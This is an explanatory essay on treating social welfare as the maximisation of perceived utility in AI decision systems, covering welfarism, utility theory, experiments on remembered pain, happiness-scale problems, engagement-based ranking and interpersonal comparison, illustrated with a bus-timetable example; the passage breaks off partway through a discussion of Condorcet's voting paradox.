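# Social welfare as the maximisation of perceived utility in AI decision systems

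## What it means to maximise perceived utility for a society

To maximise social welfare, a decision-maker scores each possible outcome by how good it is for each person, combines the scores into one number, and picks the outcome with the highest number. In the perceived-utility version, the scores come from the people themselves, through their choices, ratings or reports. Economists use social welfare maximisation to compare taxes, health programmes and climate policies, and some AI researchers want to make it the objective of systems that decide for many people at once. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider a system that would set tax rates and public spending. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that welfare should be a core criterion for learning algorithms in social settings.

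Suppose a bus company lets a system pick one of three timetables. Three passengers, Ann, Ben and Cara, rate each timetable out of ten, and the system adds up the ratings.

| Timetable | Ann | Ben | Cara | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The sum picks timetable A, with 20 points against 18 for B and 15 for C.

The idea of maximising a society's utility is much older than AI. Jeremy Bentham, at the end of the eighteenth century, judged laws by the happiness they produced and treated a society's happiness as the sum of its members' happiness. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth expressed this mathematically, treating pleasure as a quantity that could be analysed with calculus. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins objected that no empirical test can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and many economists limited themselves to recommendations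 that needed no such comparison. In 1938 Abram Bergson offered an alternative, the social welfare function, which he meant as a precise statement of the value judgements behind an economic recommendation. Paul Samuelson generalised it in 1947, arguing that an economist may take any ethical view that ranks all the alternatives consistently and work out what follows from it without sharing it. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, points out that society was supposed to supply the function but rarely does, so economists end up hypothesising one.

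### Four commitments

The proposal packs together four claims that a person could accept or reject separately:

1. Only utilities matter. If two outcomes give everyone the same utility, they are equally good, whatever else differs between them.
2. A person's utility is what that person perceives it to be.
3. Everybody's utilities combine into one number for each outcome.
4. The system should choose whatever makes that number largest.

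The first claim is usually called welfarism. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) describes utilitarianism as a special case of welfarism that judges a set of utilities by their total. A welfarist could instead look at the utility of the worst-off person, or use some other formula. Welfarism excludes some serious positions, though. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) names libertarians, who consider an outcome to be just when it came about through property, contract and voluntary exchange, and perfectionists, who aim at greatness in culture or science regardless of its effect on individuals.

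One can accept the first claim without the second. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, the economist Ng (1990) defends both doctrines but argues that preferences and welfare diverge, and that when they do, utilitarians should count welfare.

The third claim is probably the easiest to underrate. If every outcome has a number, any two outcomes can be compared, and "we cannot say which is better" is never an available answer. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, doubt that societies have such complete preferences. They suggest that an AI system should follow only the partial ranking on which people generally agree, and that other choices should be left to governance or to the free choice of whoever operates the system. In the timetable example, Ann and Ben both prefer A to B and B to C, while Cara has the opposite order, so the three agree on no pair, and A comes first only because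 their utilities are added together.

Many utilitarians reject the fourth claim as advice to people. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes a criterion of rightness (what makes an action right) from a decision procedure (what to think about when acting). Utilitarians accept total well-being as the criterion, but almost all discourage using it as an everyday decision procedure.

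### What "perceived utility" means

"Perceived utility" has no settled meaning. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models two AI agents competing for a village's custom, and defines perceived utility as the payoff a villager actually gets, plus an altruistic part that reflects harm to others, plus a bias in perception. Other authors avoid the phrase and distinguish between kinds of utility instead. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) separates decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's decision, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain of living through it. Standard welfare economics mostly ignores this distinction. Kasy notes that it uses utility to mean both what people maximise when they choose and what counts as good for them.

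In the sense that fits the proposal, perceived utility is how good an outcome is for a person by that person's own estimate, as revealed by choices, ratings or reports. This sense is wider than decision utility and simpler than Lewis-Sandy's composite. Perceived utility differs from well-being, which is how well the person's life actually goes. If Cara misread timetable A and overlooked the early bus that would suit her, her perceived utility is still 1, though the timetable may be better for her than she thinks.

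Defining utility as what people perceive rules out one defence of the sum. If a critic says that Cara's loss under A should weigh more, a defender could rescale Cara's numbers until the total reflects this, and could answer every later objection the same way. Sen discusses this manoeuvre and says that it meets little resistance "mainly because it says so little". Numbers adjusted to match moral importance will add up to moral importance, but they no longer describe what Cara perceives. Under this definition the numbers are facts about people, so a defender has to argue separately that their total should be maximised.

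### Utility functions and lotteries

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Berdoz and Wattenhofer rely on a theorem of Gérard Debreu, which shows that such a function exists if the person can compare any two outcomes, the comparisons never run in a circle, and the preferences are continuous (tiny changes in an outcome do not flip a strict preference). Infinitely many functions then represent the same preferences, because any transformation that keeps the numbers in the same order also keeps the ranking. For example, 10, 8 and 5 represent Ann's ranking just as well as 100, 9 and 0.

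Some preferences cannot be represented by a utility function. Korinek and Balwit give the example of lexicographic preferences, which work like alphabetical order. A passenger has such preferences if they refuse any increase in accident risk, however small, to save time, and compare travel times only when two services are equally safe. If risk and time both vary continuously, no way of assigning each option a single number can reproduce these preferences.

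Numbers that only rank options are of little use for adding. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive more informative numbers from people's choices between lotteries. Suppose Ann can have timetable B for certain or enter a draw that gives her A with some probability and C otherwise. She takes the draw if A is certain to come up and B if C is certain, so at some probability in between she is indifferent. If that probability is 60 per cent, and her utility is 1 for A and 0 for C, then her utility for B is 0.6. This matches her ratings of 10 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. If she were indifferent only at 80 per cent, B would be worth 9 on the scale from 5 to 10, and her rating of 8 would understate how much she values B when she faces a risk.

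By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if they prefer a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, they also prefer the first to the third. Continuity guarantees that a tipping point like Ann's 60 per cent exists. Independence means that mixing the same third prospect into both options doesn't change the preference. For example, if Ann prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and no bus to a coin toss between B and no bus.

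The numbers in the theorem summarise Ann's choices, which could be selfish or generous. The theorem doesn't imply that she has these numbers in her head or wants to maximise anything. The numbers' zero point and unit are arbitrary, so 10, 8, 5 and 1, 0.6, 0 describe the same preferences. The ratio between her differences stays the same, with the step from C to B one and a half times the step from B to A. The theorem doesn't relate Ann's steps to Ben's, so adding them requires a common scale from another source. People also break the axioms, especially independence, in well-known laboratory experiments.

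A social welfare function scores outcomes for a society as a utility function scores them for Ann. Kasy writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where each V is the welfare of one person and F is the rule for combining them. In the bus case F is addition. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), an AI paper that searches for governance rules among interacting agents, takes over the Bergson–Samuelson version in this form, a general map from everyone's utilities to a single number, and repeats the old warning that nobody can choose a specific F without a value judgement. (Kenneth Arrow used the same name for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social ranking, and proved that no such rule meets a short list of modest conditions.)

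The last piece is the policy. In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, not a government policy on something like transport. For each situation, it specifies which action to take or the probability of taking each one. An example is "Collect the ratings, add them, and run the timetable with the highest total."

### Two claims inside "can be modelled"

When someone says that social welfare can be modelled as a function to maximise, they may mean that a function can represent a coherent social ranking, or that an AI agent should be given that function as its goal. The evidence for the first claim is mathematical and fairly strong, but it does not support the second.

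Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider procedures that turn people's utility functions into a complete social ranking of outcomes. They require such a procedure to work for every possible set of utilities, to rank any two outcomes without reference to a third, and to place one outcome above another when everyone strictly prefers it. It must also use only the information the utilities carry, so it cannot treat a bare ranking as a measure of intensity. For any procedure that meets these four conditions, there is a function W of the utilities such that an outcome with a higher W always ranks higher. Considerations other than utility can only break ties in W. At this stage, W describes a ranking that the procedure has already produced.

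The paper then defines an agent as aligned exactly when its actions always maximise expected social welfare, W, summed over the future with later welfare discounted. This is a reasonable proposal, and it has the merit of specifying in advance what the agent is for. But no theorem shows that, because the best outcome has the highest W, we should build an agent that pursues W.

The step could fail in at least three places. The first is that many functions represent the same ranking but can lead to different choices when the agent is uncertain. The totals for timetables A, B and C are 20, 18 and 15, and their squares are 400, 324 and 225, so both functions rank A first and C last. Now suppose the system can either introduce B today or apply to the regulator for A, with a 58 per cent chance of approval and C as the fallback. The application has an expected total of 17.9, so a system that maximises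 the total introduces B. Its expected square is 326.5, which is more than 324, so a system that maximises the square applies for A. The company cannot choose between these systems from the ranking of the three timetables alone. One reply is to require that society's own preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which fixes the function up to the choice of zero and unit. John Harsanyi used this approach to arrive at a weighted sum of utilities, although *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016) recounts that Sen and John Weymark strongly resisted his claim to have justified utilitarianism.

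Secondly, an agent only ever has an estimate of W, which can be wrong about society's ranking even though W itself represents that ranking exactly. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's planner works from a sample of people who assess predicted futures, and from an approximate model of how actions change the world. Korinek and Balwit apply the same point to politics. They argue that a perfect altruist who runs an AI system for everyone's benefit becomes a dictator if the altruist misjudges what society prefers or society changes its mind.

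The third gap is between the criterion for a right decision and the procedure for making one. *Types of Utilitarianism* borrows a comparison from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which physics governs the flight of a golf ball but the golfer does not calculate forces before a shot. The analogy is weaker for machines because they calculate quickly, so the objection that constant calculation wastes a person's time mostly does not apply. But working out consequences is also error-prone, and a fast machine with a poor model of the world has that problem too.

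Developers have an obvious reason to like the second claim anyway, because their systems already maximise a numerical objective and a social welfare function has the right form to serve as one. Korinek and Balwit write that the analogy with utility functions makes social welfare functions appealing because "utility maximization is a cornerstone of training AI systems", and Kasy even defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable reward.

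Rosenfeld and Xu give a better argument than convenience for making the social welfare function explicit. Developers who train a model for accuracy have already chosen one, whether or not they noticed. It gives each person utility 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and it weights everyone equally. Leaving welfare out of the design therefore does not make the design neutral, and it would be better to write the function down so that people can argue with it. Manski makes a similar case in economics, and criticises a US National Academies report on decarbonisation that called for a "fair, equitable, and just" transition without formalising any of the three words. He also warns that economists sometimes pick a welfare function because it justifies the policy they already favoured. People who check for this will catch it more easily if the function is explicit.

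### What it takes to accept timetable A

Compared with B, timetable A gives Ann 2 more points and Ben 3 more, and it costs Cara 3. The sum records a net gain of 2. To accept A on that basis, one must believe:

- that the ratings are the right evidence. Cara's 1 has to reflect how bad the timetable is for her, or else her own estimate has to stand even if she is mistaken.
- that a point is the same size for all three passengers, so that the 5 points Ann and Ben gain really are more than the 3 that Cara loses.
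- that it does not matter who bears the loss. Cara has the lowest rating under A and also under B, and the move from B to A takes points from her. Sen objects to this feature of the sum in particular: the smallest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality.
- that each passenger should have equal weight, which Rosenfeld and Xu count as a value judgement like any other choice of weights.
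- that nothing outside the ratings bears on the choice. If the company once promised Cara's village a morning bus, the promise counts only through whatever it did to the ratings.
- that Ann, Ben and Cara are everyone who counts. The drivers gave no ratings, nor did the people who live along the route or anyone who will move there next year. Kasy asks the same question on a larger scale about foreigners, future generations and animals.
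- that the system should act on the total, when it could also show the table to the three passengers and let them talk.

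## What choices, ratings and reports of satisfaction measure

The bus company could estimate how good timetable A is for Cara in four ways. It could watch whether she takes the bus, ask her beforehand how much she expects to like the timetable, ask her a month later how satisfied she has been, or message her during journeys to ask how she feels right then. Each result would count as perceived utility, but the four can differ from one another and from her well-being.

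### Choices

A choice records which of the available options a person took. *Back to Bentham?* begins with a case where this information is nearly useless. A man with profound amnesia owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The two toasters have equal decision utility for him but very different experienced utility, so someone who observed only his choices would see no reason to discard the one that shocks him.

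Choices can also reflect more than the chooser's own welfare. Manski points out that people may care how others fare, and may value or object to certain actions apart from their results. If Ben picks timetable B because Cara needs the early bus, the utility inferred from his choice includes part of Cara's welfare, and a system that adds his utility to hers counts that part twice. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to respect Ben's preferences, but someone who wants to measure how well his life goes has to subtract Cara's part, and can't tell from the choice alone how large it is.

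Economists have two standard reasons for relying on choices anyway. Nobody can observe another person's pleasure, and rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them, so their choices already show what they find pleasant. *Back to Bentham?* disputes both reasons. Psychologists have long measured how loud a noise seems or how warm a limb feels, and these sensations depend on the physical stimulus in much the same way from one person to the next. The paper argues that the same is true of pleasure and pain. In a study of colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera), an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute. The average of the observer's worst and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations.

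### The cold-water experiment

The second reason is a claim about behaviour, and Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested it on 32 male students. In the short trial, each student held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial he put the other hand through the same 60 seconds and then kept it in for 30 seconds more, while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C. At that temperature the water still hurt, but for most students it hurt less. The order of the trials varied between students, who reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. Each student then chose which trial to repeat. (The experimenters never ran the third trial.)

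The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more, so nobody who wanted to minimise pain would choose it. Yet 22 of the 32 students (69 per cent) did. Discomfort at 60 seconds was almost the same in both trials, at 8.4 and 8.3. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, 5 chose it. In a replication without the continuous reporting, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial.

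Most students could tell which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this knowledge when choosing. Their choices correlated only 0.16 with their judgements of duration, but 0.80 with their judgements of which trial had been less uncomfortable overall. The judgements of discomfort were often wrong, since on average the students said the long trial had caused less. Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by a pattern from their earlier studies. The average of the discomfort at the worst moment and at the last moment predicts fairly well how a person will remember an unpleasant episode, and the episode's length adds very little to the prediction.

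Two small samples, the main one entirely of male students, would alone be weak evidence for a general claim about human choice. *Back to Bentham?* also acknowledges that the related experiments all used short episodes in which people were passive and did not feel pleasure and pain together. But a much larger clinical trial described in the same paper found the same effect on memory. For a randomly chosen half of 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination ended. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable and had no diagnostic purpose, but these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the others did.

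A hospital system that maximised satisfaction ratings would therefore add the medically unnecessary minute for everyone. This might be defensible. The researchers ran the trial because patients with better memories of a colonoscopy might be more willing to have another when they need it, which could save lives. But this argument justifies the extra minute by the patients' health rather than their ratings, which rose even though the patients had been uncomfortable for longer.

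People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When experimenters asked people to choose between descriptions of a long and a short episode, almost everyone picked the one with less pain. When people judged such descriptions one at a time, most followed the worst-and-last pattern. Most rating systems collect a separate rating after each experience, so they use the format that produces this error.

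### Adding up the moments

One way round bad memories is to measure experience while it happens. Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would continuously register a person's pleasure, so that the happiness of a period would be the area under the curve. *Back to Bentham?* states the conditions under which this is the right calculation. Call the pleasure or pain of a single moment instant utility, with zero for a moment that is neither good nor bad. Then require three things:

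- Adding a neutral stretch of time to an episode does not change its total utility.
- Making any moment better never makes the total worse.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total makes the whole episode better, whatever comes before or after it.

These conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by ∫ v(u(t)) dt, where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and equals zero at zero. If the differences between levels of instant utility are meaningful, v is not needed and the total is the area under u(t). For example, ten minutes of pain at level 6 add up to 60 units of pain, and five more minutes at level 2 bring the total to 70. But the extra minutes lower the average of the worst and last moments from 6 to 4, so a patient who relies on memory prefers the longer episode even though a planner who adds up moments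 prefers the shorter one.

The argument depends most on the third condition, which at first looks false because whether an afternoon walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis. According to the paper, instant utility must already include such effects, so a tired person's walk gets lower numbers. *Back to Kahneman*, published in 2024, sets out two demanding criteria that follow from this. The measurement must capture every relevant aspect of the moment, and an episode must be fully independent of the other episodes with which one might combine it. The paper concludes that episodes which meet both criteria may be hard to find.

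The formula also makes the order of moments irrelevant. A holiday that starts badly and ends well gets the same total as one with the same moments in reverse, although many people would pay to have the good part last. *Back to Bentham?* offers its analysis for cases in which somebody has already decided, on other grounds, to judge by experience, and does not claim that experience is all that matters.

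### Predictions

The company has to choose a timetable before anybody has used it, so it must rely on predictions. People are not very good at predicting their own reactions. *Back to Bentham?* cites experiments in which participants could not predict how their taste for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeated consumption. Most people are also surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not especially happy.

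In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) give two reasons why people mispredict how a change will affect them. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, which psychologists call the focusing illusion. For example, while people answer a survey question about a new bus stop, the stop seems more important than it will in daily life. Kahneman and Sugden consider replacing such forecasts with the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each.

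Even a perfect forecast of a person's happiness might not reveal what they want. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) presented survey respondents with pairs of hypothetical situations and asked which option they would choose and which would give them higher subjective well-being. One pair included a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows about seven and a half hours of sleep on work nights, and another that pays $140,000 but requires unusual working hours. The two answers usually matched, but the mismatches were systematic. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status helped to explain their choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being.

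A simpler reading of these reversals than error is that people want some things besides feeling good. Faulty memory or poor forecasting can't easily explain the reversals, because each respondent chose between two options and predicted which would make them happier in the same survey. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that the research led Benjamin and his colleagues to question whether the pursuit of happiness really drives choices. The scenarios were hypothetical, so no respondent actually gave up $60,000 or sleep, but the results suggest that a system designed to maximise predicted happiness would override some people's choices even when they had understood the options.

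### Stretching the happiness scale

Satisfaction surveys usually offer a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers often score these as 1, 2 and 3 and compare averages. But the answers only give an order, so the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" may not equal the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy".

Take two towns with 100 residents each.

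| Town | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | Average with scores 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| South | 40 | 25 | 35 | 1.95 | 2.30 |

North comes out happier on the first scoring and South on the second, although both scorings keep the answers in order. South moves ahead once the gap between the top two scores is more than 1.2 times the gap between the bottom two. If South had 40 residents in each of the lower two groups and only 20 in the top one, the upper gap would have to be more than three times the lower one. If South had fewer very happy residents than North, as well as more unhappy ones, no scoring that kept the answers in order could put it ahead.

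Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that there is a further problem, because each answer covers a range of happiness. "Very happy" includes people who are content and people who are ecstatic, and the survey doesn't show how many of each there are. The usual remedy is a statistical model called ordered probit, which assumes that everyone has a hidden level of happiness, that these levels follow a bell curve within each group, and that people switch from one answer to the next at fixed thresholds. Bond and Lang show that the model can establish which group is happier on average only if the two bell curves have exactly the same spread.

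Stretching a happiness scale can reverse which of two groups has the higher average. Suppose hidden happiness follows a bell curve in each group, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in North, and mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.2 in South. North has the higher average. Replacing each level h with eʰ stretches the top of the scale but leaves every individual in the same order. The average of eʰ over a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is e raised to the power μ + σ²/2. The exponent is 1.5 for North and 1.52 for South, so South now has the higher average. If the leading group has the wider spread, stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect. The survey answers fit both scales equally well. Bond and Lang apply this argument to nine prominent areas of happiness research, and the findings at risk include the well-known one that marriage increases happiness.

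Critics reply that such reversals may be possible but implausible. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, agree that research based on reports of satisfaction would be threatened if transforming the scale could overturn many of its results, and they examine when this can happen. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* rejects Bond and Lang's assumptions about reporting. One reason to expect roughly equal steps between points on the scale is that a respondent who picks 7 out of 10 wants to be understood and knows that the reader will assume the numbers are evenly spaced.

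In 2022, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald compared people's numerical ratings of their feelings with their later behaviour, using about 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in three countries. People who gave lower ratings were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood later, and the relationship was close to a straight line. If the step from 9 to 10 were many times larger than the step from 2 to 3, one would expect a curve. This is decent evidence that the numbers reflect more than the order of people's feelings, but it isn't proof, because a curved reporting scale would also produce a straight line if the relationship between feelings and action curved the opposite way.

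A sensible precaution for a system that maximises the total is to repeat the calculation with the scale stretched at the top and at the bottom, to see how much stretching changes the recommendation. A recommendation that changes when the scale is stretched by a factor of 1.2 deserves much less confidence than one that changes only at a factor of 3.

### Getting what you want and being well off

Besides the measurement problems above, views differ on what the measurements are for. On one view, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, and on another, called preference satisfaction, to the extent that the person gets what they want. Preference satisfaction fits the respondents who would take the less happy job for the sense of purpose. It also fits well with economics, because choices are evidence of preferences.

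Its obvious weakness is that people want things by mistake, as Cara would if she had overlooked the early bus. John Harsanyi proposed to count only the preferences a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind for rational choice. This works well for Cara, since five minutes with the timetable would correct her mistake. It is less clear that it works for a school-leaver choosing between law and music. Full information would include what twenty years in each career feel like, and knowing that would make the school-leaver a quite different person, whose preferences may not be a good guide for an eighteen-year-old.

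The repair also replaces Cara's rating, which is a fact about her, with a prediction. Nobody can observe informed preferences, so a system that maximises them has to estimate what she would say if she knew more. When she disagrees with the estimate, her disagreement might show that the system is wrong, or only that she is still uninformed.

In 1974 Robert Nozick used a thought experiment, the experience machine, to argue against the view that only feelings matter. The machine would give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains and believed it was all real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine provides only the experience of this. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine.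 Close to half said they would stay, which suggests that some of the reluctance to enter Nozick's machine comes from attachment to the life people already have. Attachment doesn't explain all of the reluctance, since around half still wanted to leave a life that felt fine.

The experience machine is especially awkward for perceived utility because how a person rates life in it depends on when they are asked. Someone who declines the offer today puts a low value on life in the tank. If an operator plugs them in against their will and asks again a month later, they will sincerely report that life is wonderful.

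In ordinary life, too, people can report being content when their lives are going badly. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He called such preferences adaptive, meaning that a person stops wanting what they cannot have through a process they neither control nor notice. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, which he did not consider suspect. Amartya Sen argued that utilitarian policy based on pleasure or desire makes lasting deprivation look minor, because people who live with it, such as a beggar or a landless labourer, learn to take pleasure in small mercies. Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss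 their situation.

The same thing can happen with satisfaction scores for software. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms*, note that a user who has got used to low vision or poor internet access may report the same satisfaction as a user without these disadvantages. They would rather assess what people are able to do and be, which is the alternative Sen proposed. If a system plans bus timetables by maximising the sum of ratings, villagers who gave up hoping for an evening bus years ago will give few points to a timetable that includes one, and the bus will go to people who still expect it.

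But adaptation does not always distort people's reports. When paraplegics report that their lives are good, the most likely explanation is that they are right and outsiders misjudged their lives. The paraplegic's report and the malnourished woman's lack of complaint look the same in survey answers. Treating them differently requires an independent standard of what a person should have, such as enough food, and the purpose of using perceived utility was to avoid needing such a standard.

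A system that may discount Cara's rating because she is misinformed or has adapted is open to the charge of paternalism, since someone other than Cara decides what is good for her. Uma Narayan made a related complaint about writing on adaptive preferences. She argued that women who go along with an oppressive custom have often weighed bad options and chosen the best one available, and that outsiders who call their preferences deformed miss this. *Back to Bentham?* takes a narrower position. Its experiments undermine the argument that people should be left alone because they generally know what is good for them, but not the arguments from the value of freedom and from the risk that those with coercive power will abuse it, which the paper considers sounder.

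Those two arguments apply more to overriding people's choices than to collecting better evidence. A company that finds out about low-vision passengers and fixes its signs has not overridden anyone's choices, even if the passengers had rated the old signs 8 out of 10.

### Engagement and stated preference

Online platforms apply the choice-based measure on a very large scale. A ranking algorithm predicts which items a user will click, like or linger on, and shows those first. Sgarro and Ramachandran describe the reasoning as being that a user who spends time on videos wanted to spend it that way, and that what she wants is good for her.

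*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how inferring what users want from their choices goes wrong even when a platform wants only to make them happy. It compares the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take the bowl away.

In the model, a user sees one item after another. Each item is worth v on average to the user's considered self, and staying for another item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item the considered self still wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing. But with probability p an item also triggers an impulse, and then the user goes on to the next item without thinking about it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the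 moreishness of the content. A visit therefore has a worthwhile phase, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an impulsive tail of p/(1 − p) items. This gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away. With v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Utility of the visit |
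|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more moreish, visits grow longer until, just past the last row, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with zero utility. The length of visits does not reveal this loss. The platform could also have reached 14 items by making the content interesting for longer, with no impulses, and those visits would have been worth 7 instead of 1.

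Moreish content can raise utility in the model. Suppose that items which trigger more impulses are also somewhat more enjoyable, with v = 1.5 + 0.4p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, utility rises from 5 to 6 and visits get longer. Beyond that point visits keep lengthening, up to almost 19 items, while utility falls to zero. In this case engagement is a good guide to utility only up to p = 0.5, and the platform needs other evidence to know whether it has passed that point.

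The model assumes that the preferences of a person's considered self should count over their impulses. Many people would agree about crisps, but this is still a value judgement, and a person whose considered self is joyless and overworked might side with the impulse.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for the gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan.

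Users rated the algorithm's selection of tweets slightly higher than the chronological one overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but lower for political tweets (by 0.18). Internal tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so for politics, at least, engagement rose while stated preference fell. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (0.47 standard deviations), partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 each), and it left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17).

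Across all tweets, rather than political ones alone, the algorithm did slightly better than no algorithm at giving users what they say they want, even though it ignored those stated preferences. This doesn't fit the claim that engagement ranking simply gives people what they hate. The differences are modest, and the data come from one moment in 2023 and from volunteers who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between parties over up to three months.

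The researchers then simulated a remedy. Users had answered yes, indifferent or no for each of their roughly twenty tweets, and the new feed showed the ten with the highest scores. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed and made readers happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Apparently many people want one-sided politics on reflection as well as on impulse.

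The pool of twenty tweets may exaggerate this, because it probably held few civil tweets from the other side. In a further variant, the researchers used hostility towards opponents to break ties between tweets with equal scores. That feed contained far less hostility and did not increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. However, the researchers chose this tie-break themselves and did not derive it from users' ratings.

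## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Suppose the bus company has solved these measurement problems, so that each passenger's ratings track how good the timetables are for that passenger. Before adding the ratings up, it also has to know that a point means the same for all three passengers. Cara may rate cautiously and never go above 5, so that one of her points stands for as much as two of Ann's or Ben's. Doubling her ratings to correct for this gives 2 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C. The totals become 21, 22 and 20, so the best timetable is now B instead of A.

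### Robbins's objection

Robbins's objection from the 1930s applies here, because no observation can settle whether Cara's points are worth more than Ann's. When Cara takes the bus, pays for a taxi or accepts a gamble, she shows how she values one option against another, but she would make the same choices if all her feelings were twice as strong.

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reads Robbins as calling comparisons of different people's utilities meaningless, while a commentary in Mises Wire denies that he did. The milder reading fits better with *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997), a 1938 comment in which he tells of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's principle because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and preferred to treat people as equally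 capable of satisfaction. But he knew of no way to prove the Brahmin wrong, so he regarded his own view as an ethical assumption and not a finding of economics.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, thinks there is a fact about how different people's utilities compare, but that it is hard to communicate. He compares utility with temperature. You can teach someone what 30 degrees Fahrenheit means by pointing out that water freezes at that temperature. Cara may know exactly what her utility of 4 feels like, but she has nothing outside her own mind to point to.

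### Arrow's theorem

Economists who gave up comparisons between people still had each person's ranking of the options. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow examined what a society can do with rankings alone. The obvious method is majority voting, and the Marquis de Condorcet had already found the trouble with it in 1785. Suppose, for a moment, that the passengers rank the timetables like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
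|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ann and Cara prefer timetable A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Whichever timetable the company picks, two of its three passengers would prefer the same alternative.

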